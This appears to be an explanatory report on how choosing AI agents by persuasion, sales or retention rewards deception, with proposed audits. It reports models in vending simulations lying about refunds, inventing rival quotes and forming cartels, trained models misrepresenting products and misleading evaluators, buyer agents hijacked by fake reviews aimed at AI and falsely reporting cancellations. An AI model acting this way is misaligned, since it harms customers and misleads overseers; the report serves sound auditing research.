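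False claims do not seem to persuade people better than true ones. A model told to make up facts was no more persuasive, although this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The 2025 study also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The false claims probably arise because an AI under pressure to say a lot becomes careless. Selection would still favour such an AI, because a false claim helps as much as a true one and takes less effort to find.

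In the 2026 experiments, how often a speaker's claims were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). People who heard false claims felt they had learned a lot just as often as people who heard true ones. A company therefore cannot tell whether its agent is accurate by asking users "Did you learn something?" or "Was this honest?"

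*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported a similar problem in ordinary training. Models trained with an imperfect reward to answer questions and write programs learned to convince human evaluators even when the output was wrong. With a perfect reward, given only for a right answer or a program that passed every test, the models were correct more often, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, evaluators said they were unsure because the explanations were often unconvincing. A company that compared these models by approval would have had little reason to choose the more accurate ones.

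Later studies have found the same gap with other signals. In one, an assistant trained on simulated shoppers' ratings learned to misdescribe televisions. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, ordinary people failed to notice false claims by some of the most capable models of the time, on issues they had their own opinions about, so the problem isn't limited to inattentive paid evaluators or small models.

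### Why eight weeks did less than one conversation

People in these experiments had agreed to sit down and discuss a political issue. In daily life, an AI has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally.
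- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

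*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in persuasion experiments has carried over to the real world, even though every political campaign has access to the technology. This is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment because covert campaigns are hard to detect.

The result is less reassuring about agents that sell or advise. The covert chatbot may have had little effect because people seldom mentioned the policy, not because they resisted its arguments. Someone who asks a shopping agent which television to buy, however, raises the subject themselves. Eight weeks of asking for advice on one subject may therefore have a much larger effect than the eight weeks of ordinary use measured in the experiment.

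An effect can also be too small to worry voters but large enough to influence which version of an agent a company selects. Suppose half of an agent's users would buy a product anyway, and a new version of the agent covertly raises that share by 1 percentage point. An A/B test with about 39,000 users per version has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could easily select for covert influence of this size without anyone intending it or knowing where the extra sales came from.

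### Momentary agreement and lasting change

Most of the change in opinion disappears within a year. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the later experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

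Because the influence fades, a rating or purchase at the end of the conversation reflects the full 12.9 points, while a renewal ten months later would reflect something closer to 1.9. A developer who selects by sales can therefore reward an agent for enthusiasm that lasts only a day. The fading may even make things worse for the customer, who no longer believes in the product but still has to pay off the loan. Fading does not prove that the original influence was bad, since people forget good evidence too.

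Hackenburg and colleagues consider it an open question whether an agent that talks to people every week could renew their beliefs before those beliefs fade. The eight-week experiment suggests that occasional covert remarks have little cumulative effect, but it didn't test repeated conversations in which the agent openly argued for something.

### From politics to personal decisions

People could be easier or harder to influence on personal decisions than on political opinions. They may have held their political views for years, and they lose little if they are wrong. When choosing a pension or a surgeon, they often have no firm opinion and want the agent to give them one, but they also have a strong reason to check its advice.

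An AI's effect on people's opinions can be unrelated to its effect on actions such as signing petitions, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which is cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Fact-filled conversations, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act. A developer therefore cannot use a test of political opinions to predict how strongly an agent will influence purchases.

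People may also like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how they would split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won a lottery. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. In the Save the Children experiment, Claude had instructions to raise money and the sum was only £1. Either difference could explain why Claude changed people's behaviour and ChatGPT did not.

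*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 233 people making personal decisions, either financial, such as what to buy, or emotional, such as how to resolve a conflict. Agents with hidden objectives steered them towards harmful choices, even when the researchers had not told the agents which tactics to use. This is closer to selection by feedback than the political experiments are, because selection gives an agent a goal without specifying how to reach it. However, the sample was small, and participants made the decisions as part of a study.

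### Does it help to notice manipulation?

If people can resist manipulation when they notice it, a company could protect its users by pointing out manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 Americans who asked an AI for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. It might use flattery, scarcity or appeals to authority to do so.

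About half the participants saw a warning after the AI's third reply. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply and named the kind of pressure. Participants who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and the aim behind it. People who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than those who did not. They also rated the AI as less reliable and less ethical, and its advice as more biased.

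The lower ratings may be as useful as the protection, because they suggest that people penalise manipulation once they can see it. A developer could show disclosures to a few hundred testers and use their ratings to compare agents, even if it never shows disclosures to customers.

It is hard to know what to disclose. The researchers had the AI plan its tactic before each reply and took the tags from that plan. Identifying tactics from the text of the replies alone was much harder. Two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model's labels barely matched theirs (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). A developer may be able to read its own agent's plans, but if it penalises plans that mention manipulation, training could produce an agent that manipulates people without mentioning it in its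 plans.

It is also unclear whether the disclosures made people more discerning or just more suspicious. Both groups talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rejected good advice from an honest AI if they had been falsely warned about it. Another experiment suggests they might. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 people about an economic misconception they held. Warnings that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less able to correct the misconception.

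Warnings may have no effect if they give people no reason to doubt the message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, although most people believed the label. It seems a disclosure needs to tell people what the agent is doing and why, and it has to be accurate.

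### Scoring persuasion and accuracy together

Because listeners rarely notice false claims, a developer has to measure accuracy separately and combine it with a measure of influence. This is easiest for questions with a known answer. Suppose an agent recommends the right answer in a share a of cases and moves people d points towards whatever it recommends. If it is equally persuasive when right and when wrong, it moves people towards the truth by an average of

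a × d − (1 − a) × d = d(2a − 1).

With invented numbers, a less persuasive agent can come out ahead:

| Agent | Persuasion (d) | Share of right answers (a) | Average movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 95% | 7.2 |
| Forceful | 12 | 75% | 6.0 |

A developer who selects by persuasion alone would choose the forceful agent. If that agent learned to express doubt when unsure, and so moved people by only 4 points when wrong, its score would become 0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 4 = 8, which is higher than the careful agent's. The developer should therefore measure persuasion separately for right and wrong answers, so that an agent scores higher when it shows how sure it is.

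With this score, an agent that is right only 75% of the time could still win by becoming persuasive enough, since moving people by 20 points would score 10. A developer who can't accept that error rate should first exclude agents below a minimum accuracy and then compare the rest.

Checking facts is also not enough, because, as AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out, arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission. An agent could truthfully list six advantages of a pension fund and leave out its fees. Many political and personal questions also have no single right answer. For these, a developer can compare the agent's influence with that of balanced information:

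1. Choose decisions on which the agent gives advice. For each one, ask specialists who disagree with one another to write a short summary that they all consider fair.
2. Randomly assign people to discuss the decision with the agent, read the summary, or talk to the agent about something unrelated.
3. Ask everyone how strongly they favour each option before, immediately afterwards and a month later. Record what they choose, if the choice is real.
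4. Have fact-checkers assess the agent's claims without knowing how persuasive it was.

Suppose people who talked about something unrelated rate a pension fund 40 out of 100, people who read the balanced summary rate it 50, and people who talked to the agent rate it 75. Balanced information justifies a 10-point increase, but the agent raised ratings by 35 points. Even if every claim the agent made was true, people who talked to it ended up 25 points from the informed rating, while those who learned nothing about the fund were 10 points away.

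The average rating can hide errors in opposite directions. If the fund suits some people and not others, a good agent should raise the first group's rating and lower the second's, which might leave the average unchanged. The developer can ask the specialists which participants the fund suits and analyse the two groups separately.

The developer needs both the immediate and the later answers, because the immediate ones measure the agent's effect right after the conversation and the later ones measure how much of it lasts. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the average rating falls from 75 to 54, only 4 points above the summary's 50. The later rating alone would make the effect look almost harmless, even though anyone who signed up on the day of the conversation did so when the average was 75.

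## Auditing agents that are judged by sales and deals

Companies usually judge agents that sell or negotiate by sales, revenue and prices, which they record anyway, and seldom measure how much a conversation changes people's beliefs. A sale shows that the pitch worked, but not that it was true, and many buyers never find out whether it was. To judge such an agent, someone has to compare what it said and did with facts the buyer did not have.

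### Training a model to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models on customers' choices. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics from the products' Amazon descriptions, with instructions to stay true to them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 shoppers with different personalities, and each shopper chose one pitch from every pair. In two further tasks, the models wrote campaign speeches for simulated voters and social media posts about news articles for simulated readers.

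El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce whichever of two pitches most shoppers chose, and discards the other. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each shopper thought of both pitches. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check for misrepresentation in pitches for 1,024 new products.

According to the abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The abstract that El and Zou published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 has the same figures. But the two numbers come from different training methods:

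| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |

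The 6.3 figure means that Llama's share of wins after rejection fine-tuning was 6.3 percentage points above one half. Misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% with that method. The abstract's election figures even mix two models. The 4.9-point gain in vote share is Llama's, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language are Qwen's, which gained 2.4 points with that method. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method.

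In the sales task, the table shows no clear trade-off between selling and honesty. Misrepresentation rose most for Qwen, which barely improved at selling.

The percentages are also based on small numbers of flagged pitches. Llama's 14.0% rise is an increase from about 23 to about 27 pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times. Two runs flagged 26 pitches both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the other run, which flagged 18 before and 28 after.

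Even if the rise is real, it explains little of Llama's success. If every flagged pitch had won every contest, these pitches would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points, since they were 2.6% of the pitches and would have won half their contests anyway. The rest must come from things GPT-4o did not flag, such as clearer writing or vague exaggeration. In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, it praised the "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it promised soft silicone, which was not in the description.

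The true rates may be higher than the table suggests. GPT-4o was instructed to judge whether each pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive trade practices, not to compare each claim with the product description. When El and Zou checked its answers against human labels on 20 pitches, it had caught 8 of 10 misrepresentations and raised no false alarms.

Other results in the paper give more reason for concern. When El and Zou described the shoppers only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, Llama with text feedback won 57.1% of its contests, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. This time the rate was higher in all three runs. On social media, Qwen with text feedback won 57.5% of its contests, while the share of its posts with numbers that were not in the article rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. One post raised the death toll of a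 bombing from 78 to 80.

But Llama's share of such posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though it also won more contests. Qwen with text feedback gained 7.75 points with the second group of shoppers, while its rate of misrepresentation barely changed (1.17% to 1.24%). So training on an audience's choices sometimes makes a model less truthful, and a developer cannot predict from the gain in sales whether truthfulness will rise or fall.

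El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between Llama's pitches from before and after training with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result, so a company can probably use simulated shoppers to make its pitches more appealing to people. Neither the people nor the simulated shoppers could find out whether a claim was false. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims because they can check them elsewhere, but listeners in the earlier persuasion experiments rarely noticed such claims.

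The training was also light, at one pass through 1,024 products. A company that trains on every sale for months would train its model much more heavily. The model's supplier may not object. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data as unsafe but accepted their sales and social media data.

### Running a business for profit

An agent can take several messages to mislead a customer. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It buys stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average result over five of these one-year runs.

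Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the business magazine Inc. It also lied to customers about refunds. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to the website Claude World, the model's own review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes because it had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also obtained a 40% price cut from one supplier after telling them that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it was also buying from competitors.

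Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, but much lower earnings than those of earlier models. Honesty can't account for all of the lower earnings, because Opus 4.8 also made two unrelated mistakes. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It also paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, and part of that difference could be because it didn't invent rival offers to negotiate lower prices.

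Whatever the cause, a developer who chose between the two by final balance would pick Opus 4.7, which behaved much like 4.6. The deception also returned in more capable models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. In other business simulations by the company, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might break American antitrust law but later proposed similar arrangements. Across six runs against other agents, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds.

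These results are stronger evidence of what such agents can do than of how often they would do it at work. The instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance encouraged Opus 4.6 to be ruthless. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also reports that the model inferred it was in a simulation, so it may have treated the customers as part of a game. Still, many companies give sales staff a revenue target and little other guidance, and may well instruct their agents the same way.

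### When people do not notice a bad negotiator

An agent can fail the buyer or seller it works for by bargaining badly, even if it never lies. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then received an agent with a budget of $100. The agents advertised, haggled and agreed on deals in an online marketplace without asking their owners for approval. The employees later exchanged the actual goods.

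Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same person could have a strong agent in one run and a weaker one in another, with the same goods and instructions.

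Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each more than 12% of the $20.05 average price. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out to about 4, but people's satisfaction with their deals did not differ significantly between the models either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run's results and 11 preferred the Haiku run's. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

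The experiment was too small to rule out that owners notice a little. But Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs before asking for their rankings, and ordinary customers don't get that comparison. Someone who sells a bike for $38 normally doesn't learn that another agent would have got $65, so their rating reflects the pleasure of having sold it.

This makes it hard for better negotiators to win customers through ratings. Customers also cannot easily fix the problem with instructions. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for these sellers' higher asking prices. The employees had volunteered and the market was friendly, so the gap might be larger where companies with strong agents deal with individuals who have weak ones.

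### Buyer agents under pressure

When an agent buys from a shop on its own, the shop's website may try to influence it. Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, tested 17 open models on simulated bookings and purchases. Each user wanted the cheapest option that met a stated requirement. The shop offered six options, including a more expensive one with better ratings that also met the requirement. Liu then changed one thing at a time about the shop:

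| Change to the shop | Mistake by the agent | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" and "best match" labels on the more expensive option | Books that option | 11% | 12% |
| Countdown and scarcity warning on that option | Books that option | 11% | 14% |
| Optional extra ticked in advance | Buys an extra the user does not want | 0% | 11% |
| Two unnecessary "recommended" fields on the form | Sends a detail the shop does not need | 2.4% | 58% |
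| Review telling AI assistants to book the more expensive option | Books that option | 12% | 33% |
| Review asking AI assistants for two personal details | Sends at least one of them | 0.7% | 41% |

The agents mostly ignored sales tactics aimed at people, but a fake review written for machines nearly tripled the number of bad purchases. The agents' resistance to labels may depend on the user's clear rule. Liu suggests this may partly explain why agents chose the best product far less often in *CAVEAT*, another benchmark, whose shops used sponsored placement, preselected bundles and drip pricing, which reveals fees one at a time during checkout.

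In Liu's tests, larger models generally served users better, and the best model handled 82% of cases without any error. Liu did not test the strongest commercial models. Greater capability may not help everywhere, though. *DECEPTICON*, a test of dark patterns on websites, found that larger models were more susceptible to these designs, which steer people into choices they would not make if the options were presented plainly.

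Liu also had agents cancel subscriptions on websites that offered discounts or a pause instead. When the user asked to cancel and ruled out such offers in advance, agents accepted none in 1,343 attempts. When the user only asked to cancel, agents accepted an offer in 168 attempts, all by four models, one of which did so every time.

In 440 attempts on obstructive sites, agents failed to cancel the subscription, and in 184 of these they told the user that it was cancelled. These users may be satisfied with the agent and keep paying without knowing it. The agent's developer would then record a good rating and the subscription company a renewal, so both feedback signals would reward the failure.

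### Do AI buyers keep sellers honest?

An AI buyer could make cheating less profitable, in terms of the repeat-dealing condition, by noticing more of it and switching sellers more readily. It can read the full specification of every product in a shop, compare prices including all fees and remember which sellers' goods were returned. If the watch case's specification lists its material, an AI buyer can catch a false claim that it is silicone before paying. For many facts, it could undo the damage done when people stop checking for themselves.

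It cannot do this for facts that nobody has written down, such as how long the case lasts. It also gives dishonest sellers something new to attack. People fall for different tricks, and a seller needs thousands of real customers to find out which work. But if a million people use the same buyer agent, a seller can buy access to the underlying model and test pitches on it privately at very little cost.

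Suppose the agent chooses a product more or less often depending on how the seller words the description, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across wordings. If the seller accurately tests 1,000 wordings, the best one will on average raise the product's selection rate about 6.5 points above that of the average wording, without any improvement in the product. The same wording will work on everyone who uses that agent.

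El and Zou point out that if the real customers were models too, simulated shoppers would no longer be just a stand-in for them. The gap between training and use would shrink, and tricks learned in simulation would work better. Anthropic likewise warns that competing for AI agents' attention could become a powerful tool that does not benefit people.

Liu's results show that an agent with an explicit rule resists a misleading label fairly well, but that hostile text can take it over. When Liu removed promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields before two of the agents saw the page, the share of cases in which they gave away unnecessary details fell from 8.8% to 0.3% for one and from 9.9% to 2.9% for the other. But overall success rose by only 4 or 5 points, because most errors had other causes, such as sharing details without first asking the user as instructed. Removing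 all reviews also removes honest warnings about bad products.

Liu's shops followed a fixed script, so the tests cannot show whether sellers would become more honest when facing AI buyers. Testing that requires a market in which sellers can adapt. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source market built at Microsoft, where agents for customers and businesses search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. It measures how much customers gain and how vulnerable the agents are to bias and manipulation. A developer could train the seller agents there on their sales for several rounds and check whether customers' gains rise or fall. If customers' gains fall while sales rise, the sellers have learned to exploit the buyers.

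For now, it seems safest to expect AI buyers to hold sellers accountable for prices and written specifications, and to treat reviews and product descriptions as possible attacks on those buyers.

### Recommendations that someone has paid for

A chatbot that earns a commission is a seller but looks like an adviser. The user may see only one recommendation and have nothing to compare it with. Sponsored labels had a weak effect on Liu's agents, but those agents worked for the buyer, so the result gives little reassurance about chatbots that earn commissions. Selecting a chatbot for revenue rewards it for favouring whatever brings in money, even if nobody tells it to.

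An auditor cannot tell from sales figures whether a commission affects a chatbot's advice, since a product may sell well because it is good or because the chatbot pushes it. To separate the two, the auditor can take pairs of products that experts consider equally suitable for a given request, attach the commission to one of each pair by coin toss, and put the request to the chatbot many times. If the chatbot recommends the product with the commission 65% of the time, the commission has raised that product's share of recommendations 15 percentage points above an even split.

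The auditor should then repeat the test with unequal pairs, in which the commission is always on the worse product, and compare the results with those for the same pairs without a commission. If the chatbot recommends the worse product 5% of the time without a commission and 12% with one, then 7 in 100 users receive worse advice because of the payment. Both tests also work for a chatbot that is trained on its revenue but given no information about commissions, provided that the commissions stay in place during training.

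### How to audit a sales agent

An audit should cover what the agent promised, what happened afterwards and how it treats customers who know less than it does. The auditor should not earn a bonus from the agent's sales.

1. **Compare claims with product facts.** Draw a random sample of conversations, including those that did not end in a sale. List every factual claim and mark it as supported by the product data, contradicted by it or absent from it. Record important facts that the agent left out, such as fees. A language model can do the first pass, but people should check everything it flags and a random sample of what it does not flag.

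2. **Use a large enough sample.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation from 1% to 1.5% of pitches, an auditor needs about 7,700 pitches from each version of the agent. El and Zou's 1,024 could not reliably detect such a change. If that is too expensive, the auditor can concentrate on products where a lie would be most tempting, such as those that lack a feature many customers want.

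3. **Follow refunds to the customer's account.** For each complaint, have someone decide from the records whether the customer was entitled to a refund. Then check what the agent promised and what the customer received. A total such as Opus 5's $8.54 means little until one knows how much the agent owed. Report the share of valid claims that it paid and the share of promised refunds that never arrived.

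4. **Trace returns back to the pitch.** If customers who heard that a case was silicone return it more often than others, the claim is probably costing them something. A low return rate is not proof of honesty, because the agent may have made returns difficult. Contact a random sample of buyers who did not complain, tell them the relevant product facts and ask whether they would buy again.

5. **Send informed mystery buyers.** These are testers who pose as customers and already know which product suits the person they are playing. In some cases the right answer should be the cheapest product, a competitor's product or no purchase at all. Each tester should present the same needs in two ways, once as someone who has read the specifications and once as someone who knows nothing about the subject.

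6. **Repeat negotiations with a different agent.** Give two agents the same item, the same instructions and the same counterparty, as Project Deal did, and compare the prices. Owners cannot supply this information in a rating.

7. **Check a buyer agent's reports against the shop's records.** Have it shop on a clean page and on versions with fake reviews, extra fees and retention offers. Then look up what it ordered, which personal details it sent and whether the subscription has really ended.

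The mystery buyers' results might look like this, with invented numbers for a case in which the basic plan is the right choice:

| How the buyer appears | Agent recommends the premium plan |
|---|---|
| Well informed | 6% |
| Uninformed | 24% |

Since both buyers need the same plan, the 18-point gap is a sign that the agent takes advantage of buyers' ignorance. If it had recommended the premium plan to 24% of each group, the cause would more likely be poor judgement, and better product data might fix it.

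Mystery buyers are useful only if the agent thinks they are real customers, since it may behave well when it recognises a test. They should use ordinary accounts, write the way real customers do and spread their purchases over several weeks. They should also complete some purchases and ask for refunds, since an agent may be honest only until it has the money. Auditing is easier in real businesses than in simulations. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies, where agents make all the business decisions and customers can write to them. An auditor there could ask a customer whether a refund arrived.

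Auditors can then use the findings to correct the sales figures. Suppose one version of an agent makes 1,000 sales in a test and another makes 1,060 with the same number of customers. The auditors estimate that 2% of the first version's sales and 9% of the second's depended on a false claim or an unsuitable recommendation. Excluding those sales leaves 980 for the first version and about 965 for the second, so the second no longer leads. The difference of 15 is too small to determine which version makes more sales honestly, but the second misled about 95 customers and the first about 20.

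## Telling loyalty from obstructed exit

A subscription business earns most of its money from customers who renew. Under automatic renewal, customers renew by doing nothing, so the company records the same renewal for a satisfied customer, one who has forgotten the subscription, one who gave up halfway through the cancellation form, and one whose buyer agent wrongly reported that it had cancelled. This weakens the apparent advantage of renewals over ratings, which is that people keep paying after months of experience with the product.

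### What happens when a payment card expires

Telling these customers apart requires a moment when doing nothing ends the subscription. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses the replacement of payment cards. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to give the company the new card's details to stay subscribed. The timing has little to do with how much the customer likes the service, so a jump in cancellations when cards are replaced suggests that some people had been paying without deciding to.

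The researchers used records from a large American card network to follow about 635,000 subscriptions for two years. The subscriptions were to ten popular services, which the researchers are not allowed to name. In an ordinary month, the average service lost 2% of its original subscribers. During the two months around a card replacement, it lost 8% a month. The loss rate rose at all ten services.

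Einav and colleagues built two models to estimate what this is worth to sellers. In both, a subscriber's net value v, which is the value they get from the service minus its price, changes from month to month.

- In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about the subscription in a given month with probability λ, and then cancels if v is below zero. A card replacement makes everyone think about it. The average estimate of λ was 0.18, which means an active decision about every five and a half months.
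- In the switching-cost model, subscribers always pay attention, but cancelling takes effort worth κ, so they stay as long as v is above −κ. When the card changes, staying is what takes effort, and they stay only if v is above κ.

Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% (range 14% to 230%) over what it would have been if subscribers were fully attentive. In the switching-cost model, the average increase was 120%.

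Because inertia differs so much between services, it can change which one looks best. The inattention estimates imply the following average subscription lengths over ten simulated years:

| Service | With the estimated inattention | With full attention |
|---|---|---|
| I | 72 months | 34 months |
| H | 66 months | 46 months |
| G | 24 months | 20 months |
| B | 14 months | 4 months |

Someone selecting by retention would choose service I, which keeps its subscribers the longest of the ten. If all subscribers were attentive, service H would rank first and service I fourth.

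The jump in cancellations is solid evidence that many people were paying out of inertia, but the size of the revenue effect is less certain. Some people may have moved the subscription to a different card, which the data would record as a cancellation. Einav and colleagues found that purchases of petrol and groceries returned to their old level after a card was replaced, so people had not stopped using it. But they could have kept buying groceries with that card while moving the subscription to another, since they had to enter card details anyway.

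Some subscribers who lapsed may also have wanted to stay but missed the request for new card details. About 20% of those who left a service for at least two months came back during the study period, yet the revenue estimates treat every leaver as lost for good. The estimates also err in the other direction, because some merchants receive new card details automatically and their subscribers never face a decision. When the researchers allowed for this, the estimated effect of inertia grew.

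The estimates also treat the original set of subscribers as fixed. Einav and colleagues discuss a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain at a European newspaper, in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically than when it ended automatically. Some customers evidently expect to forget to cancel. A company that looks only at retention misses the people who didn't sign up because of automatic renewal.

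Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more than the effort of cancelling, though they call the evidence circumstantial. The distinction matters to a designer because a reminder helps people who have forgotten, while people who remember but cannot find how to cancel need a simpler way to do it.

### Designs that make people stay

Some inertia arises without any help from the seller. Companies can add to it with dark patterns, four of which bear directly on staying:

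| Design | How it keeps people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cancellation | They cannot find the way out | The button sits at the bottom of a page about something else |
| Forced steps | They give up or click the wrong button | Each page offers a discount, a pause or a reminder |
| Guilt-inducing wording | Leaving feels like a loss or a mistake | A message urges them not to give up film nights |
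| Automatic renewal | Doing nothing counts as agreement | A free trial becomes a paid plan, with the price in small print |

Automatic renewal does not belong in this table when the company states it clearly. Most people would not want to lose their phone service because they forgot to renew it. Automatic renewal becomes a dark pattern when the company hides the terms or makes it hard to switch off.

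In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns of every kind. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sites, according to the summary in *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022). This count is a poor measure of how often companies obstruct cancellation, because many shops sell goods without a subscription. Obstruction may be more common among subscription businesses. Einav and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fraccaroli, Mahoney and Thabet, who found that many newspapers make it difficult to cancel.

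*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports randomised experiments that measured how much such designs change what American consumers do. In the first, participants answered decoy questions about privacy. The researchers then told them they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, which they could decline. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although nobody charged them.

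One group could decline easily, and the others had to get past either mild or aggressive dark patterns. Compared with the first group, people who faced the mild version were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled, and those who faced the aggressive version were almost four times as likely. Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people.

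Mild designs are therefore the greater danger in a selection process. A company that tracked both retention and complaints would reject the aggressive version and keep the mild one, which still more than doubled the number of people who stayed. Its averages would also hide the greater harm to less educated customers.

In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective at getting people to accept the plan, while emotionally loaded wording had a moderate effect. With dark patterns, the plan's price hardly affected how many people accepted it. This suggests that a payment doesn't prove the customer values the product, although people may take more care over a subscription they sought out than over an offer at the end of a survey.

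### Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime, a membership that includes free delivery and video streaming, shows how a company can select for obstruction over many years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over Prime in June 2023. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), customers could join with one or two clicks, but to leave online they had to find and complete a process that Amazon called Iliad, which had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

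Amazon used a cancellation process called Iliad in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023. After customers found the "End Membership" button, the next page reminded them of the benefits they had used, and another offered cheaper ways to pay. The last page had five buttons, and only the bottom one ended the membership immediately. Clicking on a benefit or an offer along the way took customers out of the process without cancelling their membership.

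The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad, its Prime cancellation process, by the number of cancellations it prevented. The Arizona Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) cites internal documents leaked to Business Insider, according to which cancellations had fallen by 14% at one point in 2017. Obstruction may not explain the whole fall, since some people may have stayed because they were happy to accept a discount. Whether people kept using Prime is more informative. According to the FTC, some who began to cancel but did not finish used no Prime services in the following 30 days, so they presumably still wanted to leave.

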